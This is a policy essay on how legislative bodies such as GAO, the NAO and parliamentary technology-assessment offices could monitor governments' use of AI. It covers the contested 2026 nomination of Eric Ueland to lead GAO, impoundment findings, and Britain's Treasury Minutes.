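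The European Parliament's Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) consists of members from several committees. A small secretariat in the Parliament's research service manages STOA's studies, and outside researchers write many of them. STOA's work on AI includes a 2019 study of how to hold people accountable for algorithms, including those used by public bodies. National governments run most of the European police forces, tax offices and immigration services that a monitor would need to examine, so STOA's connection to them is indirect.

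At France's Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST), the politicians themselves investigate subjects and sign the reports, with help from a small staff of parliamentary officials. The office has 18 members from each chamber, in proportion to party strength, and a council of scientists advises them. In November 2024 three members published a report on AI after ChatGPT, with recommendations for French and international policy.

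OPECST is also the only one of the four with a strong right to government records. Its rapporteurs, the members who lead its studies, can visit state bodies and inspect documents there, much as the parliament's budget rapporteurs can. They cannot see secret material on defence, foreign affairs or state security. If they meet resistance, they can ask for the powers of a parliamentary committee of inquiry for up to six months.

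| Office | Who does most of the work | Who oversees it | Can it demand government records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST (UK) | Advisers and visiting doctoral students | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | No, although parliamentary committees can call for evidence |
| TAB (Germany) | Researchers at a contracted institute | The Bundestag's research committee | No general power of its own |
| STOA (European Parliament) | A small secretariat and outside researchers | A panel of members of the European Parliament | No general power of its own |
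| OPECST (France) | Members of parliament, with a small staff | Its 36 members | Yes, except for some secret material and court matters |

Under French law, an OPECST rapporteur could visit a tax office and ask to see how its software selects people for investigation. This power to look beyond an agency's public description would be valuable in a monitor. But the office studies everything from nuclear power to medicine, and its rapporteurs have other parliamentary work. They could examine one tax system thoroughly but would struggle to check hundreds of systems every year.

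### Whether an assessor can monitor government AI

An assessment office could contribute most before an agency starts using a system. Suppose a police force plans to buy software that scans camera footage and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. An assessor could estimate how many more people the force could watch, and propose that it record the number of cameras, alerts and officers from the first day. Without those early figures, an auditor three years later might be unable to tell how much had changed.

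Choosing these figures requires judging what matters. Richard Sclove, in a report that the Congressional Research Service discusses, criticised OTA for sometimes giving the impression that policy analysis can be objective. A fall in the number of officers per thousand cameras might be a welcome saving or the loss of people who could refuse an improper order. An assessor can't settle which it is with better statistics, but could publish both interpretations and let a bipartisan board agree on a set of measures. OTA's practice of offering options would suit this well.

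After that, an assessor could follow public inventories, court cases and research, and send agencies the same questionnaire every year. This limited form of monitoring could reveal a sudden rise in the number of surveillance systems, or an agency that had stopped answering. OTA's 1985 questionnaire produced a useful national picture even though the office relied on the agencies' own replies.

But an assessor could not check those replies against logs and case files, and an agency that hid a system from its inventory could also leave it out of its replies. The 1972 Act's duty to "furnish" information would help, but agencies still refused to give GAO records in the DOGE audits, even though GAO has a more detailed right to them.

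Technology assessment offices can therefore define the indicators and warn of risks, but they cannot reliably monitor government AI without an auditor's access. A revived OTA could rely on GAO for some of that access, because the 1972 Act gives the Comptroller General a seat on OTA's advisory council and lets OTA use the services that GAO provides to Congress. OTA could choose the figures and ask GAO to check them against agencies' records.

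## Partisanship and the choice of who leads the monitor

The fifth premise in the case for a legislative body is that both parties believe its findings. If half of Congress refused to believe them, the findings would settle little, even if a technology office chose the right figures and GAO checked them against agencies' records. President Trump's attempt to put one of his own budget officials in charge of GAO has made this premise much harder to rely on.

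People who call a monitor partisan may mean quite different things:

- The monitor is biased: it judges the same conduct differently depending on which party is responsible.
- Its opponents accuse it of bias, often just after it has criticised them, whether or not the charge is true.
- It is fair and accurate, but only one party uses its findings because the other does not want to embarrass its own president.

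A biased monitor needs new leadership or better methods, while a monitor falsely accused of bias can respond by publishing its criteria and data. These steps won't help if the party in power ignores accurate findings, so Congress also needs rules that let the minority party start an audit.

### Is GAO biased?

In September 2026 GAO found that Trump had unlawfully cancelled $810 million in spending. Russell Vought, the OMB director, replied that GAO had become "hyper partisan" and that its legal assessments depended on whether Democrats were in the White House (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*).

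Republicans who agree with Vought can point to two earlier GAO decisions. In January 2020 GAO found that OMB had broken the law by holding back military aid to Ukraine. In 2021 it found that President Biden's pause in building the border wall was lawful. GAO said the law allows delays for practical reasons, such as environmental reviews, but not because a president disagrees with Congress's policy. The distinction is reasonable, but it requires GAO to judge why an administration delayed, and the losing side can always suspect that judgment of being partisan.

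GAO has also criticised Democratic administrations. An opinion piece against the nomination, The Contrarian's *Congress Can’t Let the President Muzzle Its Watchdog*, cites GAO's findings on weaknesses in President Obama's health insurance exchange and on spending violations under Biden. Many Republicans in Congress trust GAO. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for it, spoke of bipartisan agreement that it "does a good job and is objective", according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. Morley (2025), in *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*, reported that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House oversight committee, praised the integrity of Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General.

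There is therefore little evidence of actual bias, but GAO does have a problem with one-sided requests. Democrats requested the audits of DOGE's staff and of AI at the IRS, and some agencies cited the requesters' party as a reason not to give GAO records.

A monitor of government AI could avoid some of these disputes by relying on counts. For example, GAO could define a "decision without human approval" in advance and count these decisions the same way under every administration. A Republican who disliked the figure for 2027 could then compare it with the figure for a Democratic president in 2030. The head of GAO would still have plenty of room for favouritism in choosing the definition and deciding which agencies to examine first.

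### Attacks on GAO's existence and budget

Congress has cut GAO's budget after a change of party before. When Republicans took over both chambers in 1995, they reduced it by about a quarter over two years and closed OTA in the same period. Many of them thought GAO had spent the previous decades working for Democratic committee chairs. The Contrarian's *The Senate Cannot Allow Partisanship at the GAO* puts GAO's staff at about 5,500 in 1980 and 3,200 now. Democrats also controlled Congress for part of that time and did not reverse the decline, so partisanship cannot explain all of it.

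In the latest attack on GAO, House Republicans proposed in June 2025 to cut its appropriation from about $812 million to about $415 million for fiscal year 2026. Later that year Vought called GAO "a quasi-legislative independent entity" that "shouldn't exist". The Senate did not accept the cut, and the final law in November kept GAO's funding at about $812 million.

GAO thus survived a year when one party held the White House and both chambers, because enough Republican senators still wanted it. But a flat budget buys less each year as pay and prices rise. The Contrarian's first piece, from November 2026, predicted that budget restraints would shrink GAO's workforce. GAO would struggle to add a yearly count of AI decisions at every large agency while losing auditors.

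### Dodaro's retirement and the selection commission

Dodaro had spent 52 years at GAO when his term ended on 29 December 2025. Orice Williams Brown, the acting Comptroller General since then, has worked there for 35 years.

Under the statute in govinfo's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, a vacancy triggers a commission of ten members of Congress:

- the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, a post that by custom goes to the majority's longest-serving senator;
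- the majority and minority leaders of both chambers;
- the chair and the senior minority member of the committee that oversees GAO in each chamber.

The president can ask the commission for more than the three names it must recommend.

This membership gives the majority in each chamber three seats and the minority two. The commission therefore splits five to five when different parties control the House and the Senate, and six to four when one party controls both, which is also when a president is most likely to have a friendly Congress. Republicans held six seats in 2026, and Democrats will hold six from January 2027.

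Congress created the commission in 1980, and presidents had used it three times before 2026. The last search took about a year. The commission interviewed 13 applicants, President Obama nominated Dodaro, and the Senate confirmed him without opposition in December 2010. Republicans now want a confirmation in the same period, between an election and a new Congress, so the timing alone would not be unprecedented.

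Paul seemed to want a similar search for Dodaro's successor. In December 2025 he said it would be a mistake to choose somebody "real active in political processes". But the commission did not meet in the following 11 months. The law names no chair who must convene it and sets no deadline.

### The nomination of Eric Ueland

After Republicans lost both chambers in the November 2026 election, Paul asked the commission's members to send him names. The four Democratic members complained that they had less than 24 hours to respond, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Warn Trump Is Trying To ‘Ram Through’ His Ally*. Paul also scheduled a hearing for 19 November before anyone had announced a nominee. Trump nominated Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, on 16 November.

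Ueland has worked mostly for Republicans in the Senate and the White House, including as chief of staff to Bill Frist, then Senate majority leader, and as Trump's director of legislative affairs during his first term. The choice of a top OMB official has a close precedent, although Krawzak describes it as unprecedented. In 1966, President Lyndon Johnson chose Elmer Staats to lead GAO when Staats was deputy director of the Bureau of the Budget, as OMB was then called. The Contrarian's essay on partisanship describes Staats as "fiercely non-partisan". But Staats had served under presidents of both parties, and his office was not fighting GAO over a dozen findings that it had broken the law.

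His job at OMB also creates a conflict of interest over AI. Ueland runs the management side of OMB, which includes the White House office that oversees agencies' AI rules. According to FedScoop, he suggested in April 2026 that AI could review executive orders and OMB memos to keep the government's work consistent with "presidential direction and presidential intent". A president may reasonably want this, but a monitor of executive power would examine software that checks the whole government's work against one person's wishes, and Ueland would be supervising that monitor.

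#### His assurances

At the hearing, Ueland told senators he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody" and would call things as he saw them. He said he had discussed the job with Vought only once, to say he wanted it. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026) adds that he supports GAO's existence and promised to resist interference and consult GAO's lawyers about stepping aside from cases in which he has a conflict of interest.

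Ueland was less forthcoming about GAO's findings against OMB. He said he had avoided reading them so that he would not prejudge them, and wrote that he was "not conversant" with the legal questions about withheld money. This could be proper caution in someone who may have to rule on those cases. It also spared him from contradicting either his current employer or the agency he hoped to lead.

Recusal from AI audits would be awkward for Ueland. If he stepped aside from every audit that touched OMB's AI rules, he could have little role in monitoring government AI for several years. If he stepped aside only from audits of his own decisions, he would still help decide how GAO judged the agencies that had followed those decisions.

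#### Supporters and opponents

Ueland's supporters see his experience as an advantage. James Lankford, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, called him a straightforward and fair person who understands how agencies work, according to a Politico report summarised in Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump’s nominee for comptroller general?*. Ueland argued that GAO could do better, giving it a "medium" grade and pointing to the 30 open items on its list of government programmes at high risk of waste or failure. Paul argued that waste and fraud had grown during Dodaro's time, although he blamed Congress for not acting on GAO's recommendations.

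John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, first worried that Ueland was a partisan choice for a bipartisan office. Less than a week later, he said Ueland had given him clear commitments on independence and that he would vote yes. Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* quotes Curtis's promise to use oversight to make sure Ueland keeps his word. But if Ueland breaks it, Congress can do little short of removing him.

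The law gives a Comptroller General some reason to become independent after taking office. The president cannot dismiss him, he can never be reappointed, and from January Ueland would depend on a Democratic Congress for GAO's money. But Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, could not imagine Ueland withstanding pressure from the people who had put him in office. Tillis may well be right, since Ueland could stay loyal to former colleagues even if he had no reason to fear them.

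Many former officials objected. Dodaro and his predecessor, David Walker, wrote in *Fortune* that Paul's request for names outside the commission had shocked them. WFTV reported that more than 20 former inspectors general opposed Ueland's confirmation. On 30 November, 540 former GAO employees warned in an open letter to Paul and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, that if one party regarded GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss".

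That warning applies even if Ueland would be fair. Suppose GAO under Ueland reported that immigration officers had properly reviewed nearly every detention recommended by software. Democrats would suspect him of protecting Trump, even if career auditors had checked thousands of cases and got the number right. His critics can therefore argue that GAO would be less useful under him without having to show that he would falsify anything.

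### Whether the nomination followed the law

The defenders rely on the text of the statute, which has the president make the appointment with the Senate's consent. RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), a conservative commentary, notes that the law does not explicitly require the commission's members to agree across party lines. It cites a Roll Call report that the six Republican members sent the White House three names: Ueland, the medical equipment executive Brian DeBusk and the congressional aide Roland Foster. On this view, a majority of the commission recommended three people and the president picked one of them.

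Dodaro and Walker argue that the law requires the commission to develop a list jointly. Their reading is natural even though the word "jointly" does not appear in the statute, because the law tells "the commission" to recommend people, and six members who send in names without meeting have not obviously acted as a commission. Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska, accused Congress of looking the other way on its own law, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump's Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*. Lankford, who supports Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was not sure it had followed the full spirit.

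The White House may also have chosen Ueland before it received a list. The administration had floated his name in October, according to reporting that Talking Points Memo cites. Paul later indicated that the White House had asked him to put Ueland forward. In *Trump’s GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say* (Heckman, 2026), an unnamed Senate committee aide said that the nomination had bypassed the bipartisan process.

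It is less clear that the president must choose from the list. *How the Comptroller General Is Selected*, GAO's account, describes the president as choosing from the people recommended. Mark Lee Greenblatt, a critic of the nomination, accepts that the president can pick someone else (Greenblatt (2026), in *Sinister Plot to Install ‘Project 2025’ Operative Is Busted*). The history of the statute favours Greenblatt's reading. The 1980 version had the commission submit names to the president "for consideration", and Congress's drafters later removed those words only because they thought them unnecessary.

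The Republicans' procedure was probably defective, but a proper one could have produced the same nominee. The six Republicans could have called a meeting, interviewed candidates and outvoted the four Democrats. A meeting would have let the Democrats question the candidates and propose others, and let the public hear why the majority preferred Ueland.

### The vote in the Senate

Paul's committee approved Ueland on 1 December by eight votes to seven, with every Republican voting for him and every Democrat against. Peters said Ueland had not shown the necessary independence on the law against withholding money.

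Tillis then refused to let Ueland join a group vote on the Senate floor, according to Heckman (2026), in *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*. Republicans have been confirming Trump's nominees in large groups, with one vote and a short debate for the whole group. Tillis's hold on a nominee for the Federal Communications Commission had already kept her out of a package of 103 that Republicans hoped to confirm before January, which Neenan (2026) describes in *Thuman Excluded from Senate Republicans’ Package of Trump Nominees*.

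Talking Points Memo's *Tillis Knifes Controversial Trump Nominee for GAO* concluded that Tillis was likely to kill Ueland's nomination. That may go too far, because Republican leaders can still spend floor time on a separate vote. But the 2024 elections left Republicans with only 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, and Talking Points Memo expects the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown to take over one of them in mid-December. With 52 Republicans, three defections would defeat Ueland if every senator voted and all the Democrats opposed him. Tillis, Murkowski and Susan Collins of Maine have all criticised the nomination, though that doesn't mean they will vote no.

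On 2 December Ueland was still awaiting confirmation by the full Senate. If it does not confirm him before the new Congress begins, Trump will have to submit a new nomination to a Democratic Senate. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has promised to return to the traditional selection process. Brown, the acting Comptroller General, can stay in charge in the meantime.

The defeat of Ueland's nomination would show that a few senators from the president's party can still protect GAO, but it would also depend heavily on luck. Tillis was retiring and had no primary election to fear, and Republicans had run out of time. If they had held the hearing in March, they could have waited for a chance to confirm Ueland on his own.

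### What the vacancy means for independence

The second premise, that legislative bodies are free of executive control, is much stronger while a leader is in office than while a new one is being chosen. A president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General but can wait for a vacancy. In 2026 he could also rely on his own party to leave the commission idle for most of a year.

The 15-year term lets a Comptroller General outlast the president who chose them, which reduces the pressure to please any one administration. But it also makes a poor choice hard to undo. Someone confirmed in December 2026 could serve until 2041, through four more presidential elections. The IRS's internal list of AI uses grew twelvefold in less than three years, so most of the AI this person would monitor probably does not exist yet.

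A Comptroller General who wanted to protect a president could refuse requests from minority members, stop opening audits on GAO's own initiative, assign fewer people to AI or put a difficult report through another review. None of this would require ordering auditors to lie, and each decision might look like ordinary management. Career staff could resist or complain to Congress, but they might struggle to show that anything improper had happened.

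Partisan leadership could also cost GAO money. Patty Murray, the Democratic senator who is likely to chair the Appropriations Committee from January, called it "lunacy" to give Ueland the job. If she did not trust GAO's work under him, she might give it less money or move some of its duties to an office she trusted more. GAO would then have lost support from Democrats as well as from Republicans who disliked its findings.

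### Giving Congress the whole choice

The Contrarian's first piece proposes changing the law so that Congress alone picks the Comptroller General. The idea also has support on the right. In *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process*, the free-market R Street Institute argues for reform and asks whether the present arrangement fits a legislative branch agency.

Congress already chooses the heads of some of its own agencies. An older edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch Agency Appointments* counted four heads appointed by the president with the Senate's consent and two appointed by Congress. Congress has since taken over appointing the Architect of the Capitol, who maintains its buildings. The Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of laws.

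The Constitution makes the change harder for GAO, because GAO can go to court. The Congressional Research Service (2019) explains that the president nominates officers of the United States, and that Congress can let the president, the courts or heads of departments choose lesser officers but cannot choose them itself. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people whom Congress appoints may investigate and collect information, but may not enforce the law through lawsuits.

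A Comptroller General appointed by Congress could therefore still audit agencies, publish figures and recommend changes, which is most of what a monitor of government AI would do. But they would probably lose the power to sue a president for withholding money. It is less clear that they would lose the power to sue for agency records, since congressional committees already bring similar suits. Congress could protect that power by having a committee's or chamber's lawyers sue on GAO's behalf.

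Taking the president out of the process would not remove partisanship from it. The details matter more:

| Who chooses | Who could have stopped a partisan choice in November 2026 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The president, with the Senate's consent (present law) | A few Republican senators | The president picks the person who will audit his government |
| The Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore | Nobody outside the Republican leadership | The majority picks an auditor who may suit its own president |
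| The commission, if a majority of each party's members must agree | Either party | A long vacancy if the parties cannot agree |

If Congress had followed the model of its budget office, Republican leaders could have installed Ueland without a hearing or a Senate vote. Requiring agreement from both parties would offer much better protection. It could lead to deadlock, but deadlock is less dangerous at GAO than at most agencies because a career official can run the office. Dodaro led GAO for more than two years as acting head before the Senate confirmed him.

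As acting head, Brown might reasonably hesitate to start a long, controversial project that a successor could abandon. A majority content with a cautious acting head could also leave the post vacant on purpose. Congress could set a deadline for the commission's first meeting and let any two members convene it, even if it changes nothing else in the law. National Taxpayers Union's *Selecting the Next Comptroller General* points out that few congressional offices have been through the process, which is another reason to write down the steps.

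### When one party controls Congress and the White House

A fair head solves only part of the problem, because someone also has to request audits. When one party controls both the legislature and the presidency, committee chairs have little reason to request audits that might embarrass their president, and the minority party, which does have a reason, controls no committees.

GAO has accepted minority requests in that situation before. In October 2017, with Republicans in control of both branches, three Democratic senators asked it to investigate Trump's commission on voter fraud, which was trying to collect data on voters in all 50 states. HuffPost's *Government Watchdog Agrees To Investigate Trump Voter Fraud Commission* reports that GAO agreed within about a week. But GAO said staff with the right skills would not be free for another five months. Trump disbanded the commission in January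 2018, before that time was up.

In this case, GAO was willing to examine a politically sensitive presidential project at the minority's request, but the project ended before GAO's auditors were ready. An AI system that a president set up for a few months before an election could also be gone before auditors arrived.

Congress has several ways to keep audits going under one-party control:

- A law could require GAO to publish the same AI figures every year, with no request from anyone. The president could veto it, so its supporters might have to attach it to a spending bill that he needs.
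- A committee report can also require the work, according to GAO's *Comptroller General*, and does not need the president's signature. A later majority could drop the task just as easily.
- Congress could give the minority a legal right to request audits. Germany's constitution has a comparable rule: the Bundestag must set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one.

A right for the minority party to require audits would work even when the majority and the Comptroller General were both reluctant. It might also flood GAO with requests meant to produce bad headlines. Giving the minority a fixed number of audits each year would force its leaders to choose the ones that mattered most.

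The best opportunity to pass such rules may come when different parties control Congress and the White House, as they will from January 2027. Democrats will want to examine Trump's use of AI, and Republicans can expect to be in the minority when another Democrat is president. A requirement that expired with Trump's term would not cover the next administration, and if Democrats win the White House in 2028, their interest in monitoring its use of AI may fade quickly.

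### Britain's opposition chair

In Britain, ministers normally have a majority in the House of Commons, so the hard case in the United States, when one party controls both the executive and the legislature, is the usual one. The House deals with this partly by reserving the chair of the Public Accounts Committee for an opposition MP. After Labour won the 2024 election, MPs elected the Conservative Geoffrey Clifton-Brown as chair.

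This chair has more influence than a ranking member in Congress, including a veto over the choice of Comptroller and Auditor General. In 2019 Theresa May, a Conservative, needed the consent of Labour's Meg Hillier to put forward Gareth Davies. Unlike Trump, a prime minister who wanted to move a close political ally from the Treasury to the NAO would need the chair's consent.

The British rule requires someone from the opposition to trust the candidate, but it does not exclude people with government experience. Amyas Morse, who led the NAO from 2009 to 2019, came from the Ministry of Defence. The opposition's trust is a better test of independence than whether the candidate has ever worked for the government.

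The protection has limits. All MPs vote for the chair, so a government with a large majority can help elect the opposition candidate it finds least troublesome. Government MPs usually hold most of the committee's other seats. An Act of Parliament protects the auditor's appointment, but the rule that the chair must come from the opposition is in the House's standing orders, which a government could change with a simple majority. It could then appoint an auditor with the agreement of a chair from its own party.

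No government has done so, and it would probably cause an outcry. Britain therefore relies on restraint too, but a prime minister would have to break an established rule in public, whereas American leaders only had to leave a commission idle.

The NAO sets its own programme, so it can begin an examination without being asked. Under a Labour government, it could count decisions made without an official's approval even if no Labour MP wanted it to. This makes the fifth premise easier to meet in Britain. However, a regular report on the prime minister's power would test the committee's habit of agreement more than reports on late building projects do.

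### Executive institutes and changes of government

Democrats and Republicans can accept the same score for a model's ability to carry out a cyber attack. They would find it harder to agree on an executive institute's account of how the president's own agencies used that model, particularly if the president had chosen the institute's director. An executive institute might seem less partisan than GAO because it mostly publishes technical results rather than accounts of this kind.

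Ministers can also change an institute's priorities on their own. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced, without a vote in Parliament, that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An auditor would look for bias, among other things, in software that selects benefit claims for investigation, so a monitor inside the institute could have lost part of its work because of this announcement.

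Trump's administration renamed and redirected the American institute in much the same way a few months later, and changed its director twice in 2026 without a confirmation hearing. Governments need this freedom when an institute advises them on policy, since voters may have elected them to change that policy. But if the institute is a monitor, the same freedom could let a new administration stop publishing an awkward statistic before opponents knew it needed defending.

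The contest over GAO has been much more public. Ueland had to answer questions, 15 senators voted on the record, and hundreds of former employees had two weeks to object. By contrast, a president could have appointed a friendlier director of CAISI the same day.

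## What follows from a critical report

Even a Comptroller General whom both parties trusted could not order ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify, and the NAO could not order a British department to switch off its software. The sixth premise in the case for a legislative body, that its reports still change something, therefore depends on what other people do with them.

### How a report can act

| Route | Who has to act | What they could do about an AI system | Main weakness |
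|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The agency | Put officers back in charge of benefit decisions | The agency can refuse |
| Hearing | A committee | Question the responsible official in public | A majority can choose not to hold one |
| Condition on funding | The legislature | Forbid spending on the system until it passes set tests | The president can veto the bill |
| New law | The legislature | Require a named official to approve each detention | It is slow, and the president can veto it too |
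| Court case | People whom the system affects | Use the auditor's findings to ask a judge to stop it | They may not know that an agency used it on them |
| Publicity | Voters, reporters and staff | Press ministers or managers to change course | Some officials do not mind the criticism |

A legislature's most direct way to stop a government system is to put conditions on its funding. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration was developing CAPPS II, software that would have rated the risk posed by every airline passenger. Congress barred the agency from spending money to deploy it, except in tests, until GAO reported that the software met eight conditions. These included a way for passengers to appeal and evidence that the software would not wrongly flag large numbers of people.

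In February 2004 GAO reported that the agency had fully met only one condition, by setting up an oversight board. The agency dropped the project that summer. Privacy groups and some airlines had also opposed it, so GAO's report was not the only reason. Congress then placed ten similar conditions on the project's successor, Secure Flight, and GAO did not find them largely met until 2009.

When President George W. Bush signed the 2003 law, he said his administration would treat the condition as advisory, because an agent of Congress could not hold up a programme. Congress could reduce this problem by making the funding depend on a fact, such as whether the agency has published how often officers reject the software's advice. GAO would then check that fact instead of giving permission.

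Lawsuits can also stop a system. In 2020, after a migrants' rights group sued, the UK Home Office dropped software that sorted visa applicants partly by nationality. An audit could help such a case by showing how a system works, but someone would still have to file the lawsuit.

### How many recommendations agencies carry out

After GAO makes recommendations to an agency, the agency's head has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about them. GAO lists each recommendation as open until it has evidence that the agency acted, and writes to agency heads about the most important ones. It measures its success after four years, when agencies have usually carried out between 70 and 80 percent of its recommendations.

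That is a good record for a body that cannot give orders. But a corrected date in an inventory counts as much toward the rate as a restored human check, and the rate includes changes that agencies would have made anyway. In December 2023, for example, GAO recommended that OMB issue guidance on AI that a presidential order had already required in October. OMB issued it the following March.

The record on AI is still short. DHS carried out the cybersecurity audit's recommendations within a year. The IRS audit came out only in March 2026, and the recommendations from GAO's first government-wide review will not be four years old until December 2027. Nearly all of these recommendations concern inventories, guidance, staffing and management. Agencies have little reason to resist them, so even a high implementation rate would not show that an agency would give up a system the president valued.

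### Twelve findings against the president's budget office

GAO's recent findings about withheld money are a much harder test. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains the 1974 law that limits a president's power to withhold money Congress has voted. The president may delay spending for a few reasons, such as savings from greater efficiency, but not beyond the end of the fiscal year. To cancel it permanently, he must ask Congress, and he can withhold the money for 45 days while he waits. If Congress does not pass a bill in that time, he has to release the money.

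By December 2026, GAO had found 12 violations of the Act by Trump's budget office, IBTimes UK reports. Some involved money for electric vehicle chargers, Head Start preschools, medical research and libraries, according to Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment* (2025). Michael Linden, a former OMB official, told the site that in the past a GAO finding would have been enough to make an administration change its behaviour.

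OMB tells agencies that GAO's legal opinions do not bind them, and after *Bowsher* it is right. It had already weakened the effect of GAO's findings in 2019, when it dropped an instruction that agencies report to Congress any overspending GAO found, even if they disagreed with the finding. A nonbinding opinion can still be correct, but OMB has also made it harder for GAO to reach one. It has refused GAO information, calling the requests "voluminous, burdensome, and inappropriately invasive".

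The government resumed the charger programme in August 2025, three months after GAO's finding, but by then a group of states had won a court order against the freeze. In other cases GAO's finding came too late to help much. *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*, an article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, covers an October 2026 finding about $78 million that Congress had voted for health research. By then the responsible agency had lost all the staff who managed its grants to outside researchers. An advocate for the field said the agency had not issued a new research grant in 18 months.

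GAO's quick response did not help either. On Friday 25 September 2026, Trump asked Congress to cancel more than $800 million that would expire the following Wednesday. On the Tuesday, GAO told Congress that this "pocket rescission" was illegal. The House was away until after the November election, as Freking notes in *Watchdog says Trump can’t cancel $800M in spending approved by Congress*, so Congress could not realistically act in time. Senate Democrats tried to block the move but failed. Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress* quotes Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, calling the move a "clear violation of the law".

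### GAO's power to sue

The Act gives GAO a stronger option, which works in four steps:

1. The Comptroller General sends both chambers of Congress a statement of the facts.
2. GAO waits for 25 days of continuous congressional session.
3. It sues in the federal district court in Washington, using its own lawyers.
4. If it wins, the court can order the agency to make the money available.

GAO has sued over withheld funds once, in 1975, when Comptroller General Elmer Staats sought the release of about $264 million for a home-ownership programme. The administration released the money before the court ruled. By late November 2026 GAO had not sued Trump's administration, although members of both parties had urged it to.

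In late 2025 Dodaro said GAO was holding back from suing because groups that had lost money were already doing so, and because GAO needed to be in the strongest possible position to win. His caution was understandable, because no court has ever decided whether GAO's power to sue is constitutional, and a defeat could end it. David Super, a law professor at Georgetown, was less sympathetic, saying he had once thought Dodaro's retirement would matter a great deal but was no longer convinced because GAO had "done so very little in this area".

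Dodaro's first reason is weaker than it sounds. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump withhold $4.9 billion in foreign aid despite a suit by aid groups. Attack of the Fanboy, citing Politico, reports that the Court indicated only GAO can sue over violations of the Act. That probably overstates the order, which was preliminary and relied heavily on the president's authority over foreign affairs. Roll Call's *Housing groups challenge Trump funding clawback* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and several housing nonprofits have since challenged part of the 2026 cancellation. But if judges dismiss such cases because the Act leaves enforcement to GAO, nobody will enforce it while GAO waits.

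The 25-day wait also makes a suit nearly useless when a request arrives five days before the money expires. Representative Brendan Boyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat, has proposed requiring OMB to release funds at least 90 days before they expire. This would leave GAO time to sue if it found out quickly that an agency was still holding the money.

### Why the power does not cover misuse of AI

The Act lets a court release money, but an agency that misuses AI has usually spent its money already. If immigration officers stopped reviewing the software's recommendations, GAO could not use the Act to make them resume, even if stopping were plainly illegal.

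There is one possible exception. Suppose Congress voted $50 million specifically to employ officers who review benefit decisions, and the department left the money unspent because software had replaced them. GAO could treat that as an impoundment and sue. If Congress had instead given the department a single sum to run the benefit system, the department could argue that it was free to spend the money on software. Legislators who want to keep people in these decisions could therefore fund the reviewers separately.

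Congress could not easily give GAO a general power to sue over unlawful AI, because such a power would probably conflict with *Bowsher*. It would be safer for Congress to let people affected by an AI system sue, and to have GAO publish evidence they can use.

### Britain's Treasury Minutes

In Britain, the government has to respond to each recommendation in a Public Accounts Committee report. The Treasury presents the formal reply to Parliament in a Treasury Minute, which states whether the government agrees with each recommendation and when it expects to carry it out.

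The committee's March 2025 report on government AI, based on the NAO's work, made 13 recommendations. The government agreed to all of them in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), but many of its initial target dates were in January 2026. The committee had wanted several of the answers within six months, by late September 2025.

Emran Mian, the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then began moving the dates. PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025) quotes his letter of November 2025. The website Beyond the Vote summarises two more, from 11 and 18 May 2026, both under the title *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

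| What the committee asked for | First target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A way to measure the cost of old IT | January 2026 | Moved to June, then autumn 2026 |
| Tracking of money meant for replacing it | January 2026 | Moved to May, then autumn 2026 |
| An explanation of how to close the digital skills gap | March 2026 | Mian wrote in May and again in July |
| A public plan for buying AI | January 2026 | Moved to September 2026 |
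| Progress on AI in departments' annual reports | June 2026 | Moved to December 2026 |
| Senior digital and procurement officers in departments | June 2026 | Moved to December 2026 |

Mian blamed the scale of the work, the time needed to find staff and changes in how the government is organised. According to Beyond the Vote, the May letter described only one delay on the cost of old IT, from January to autumn, although there had been two, because Mian had promised June in between.

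The committee continued to question the government. Early in 2026, its chair complained that the government's digital roadmap was "short on detail" about how and when it would deliver the expected productivity gains (Clifton-Brown, 2026). He wrote again in June, after the department had counted the skills recommendation as complete in May. In his reply of 14 July, Mian (2026) conceded that the government had no clear forecasts of its demand for AI skills, though it still planned to double the share of civil servants in digital jobs to 10 percent by 2030.

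This exchange put a named official's promises on the public record, but missing a deadline carried no penalty. Most of the delayed recommendations would also help departments adopt AI, so they are a poor test of whether the committee could restrain departments. The recommendation on algorithmic transparency records is a better test. The department promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every tool that was covered by the rules and that ministries had identified by March. The promise left out other public bodies and any tool a ministry found or bought later.

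The department also said that officials approving large digital projects now check whether AI projects comply with the transparency standard. This could work better than a deadline, because those officials can delay funding. It would still miss software below the spending threshold.

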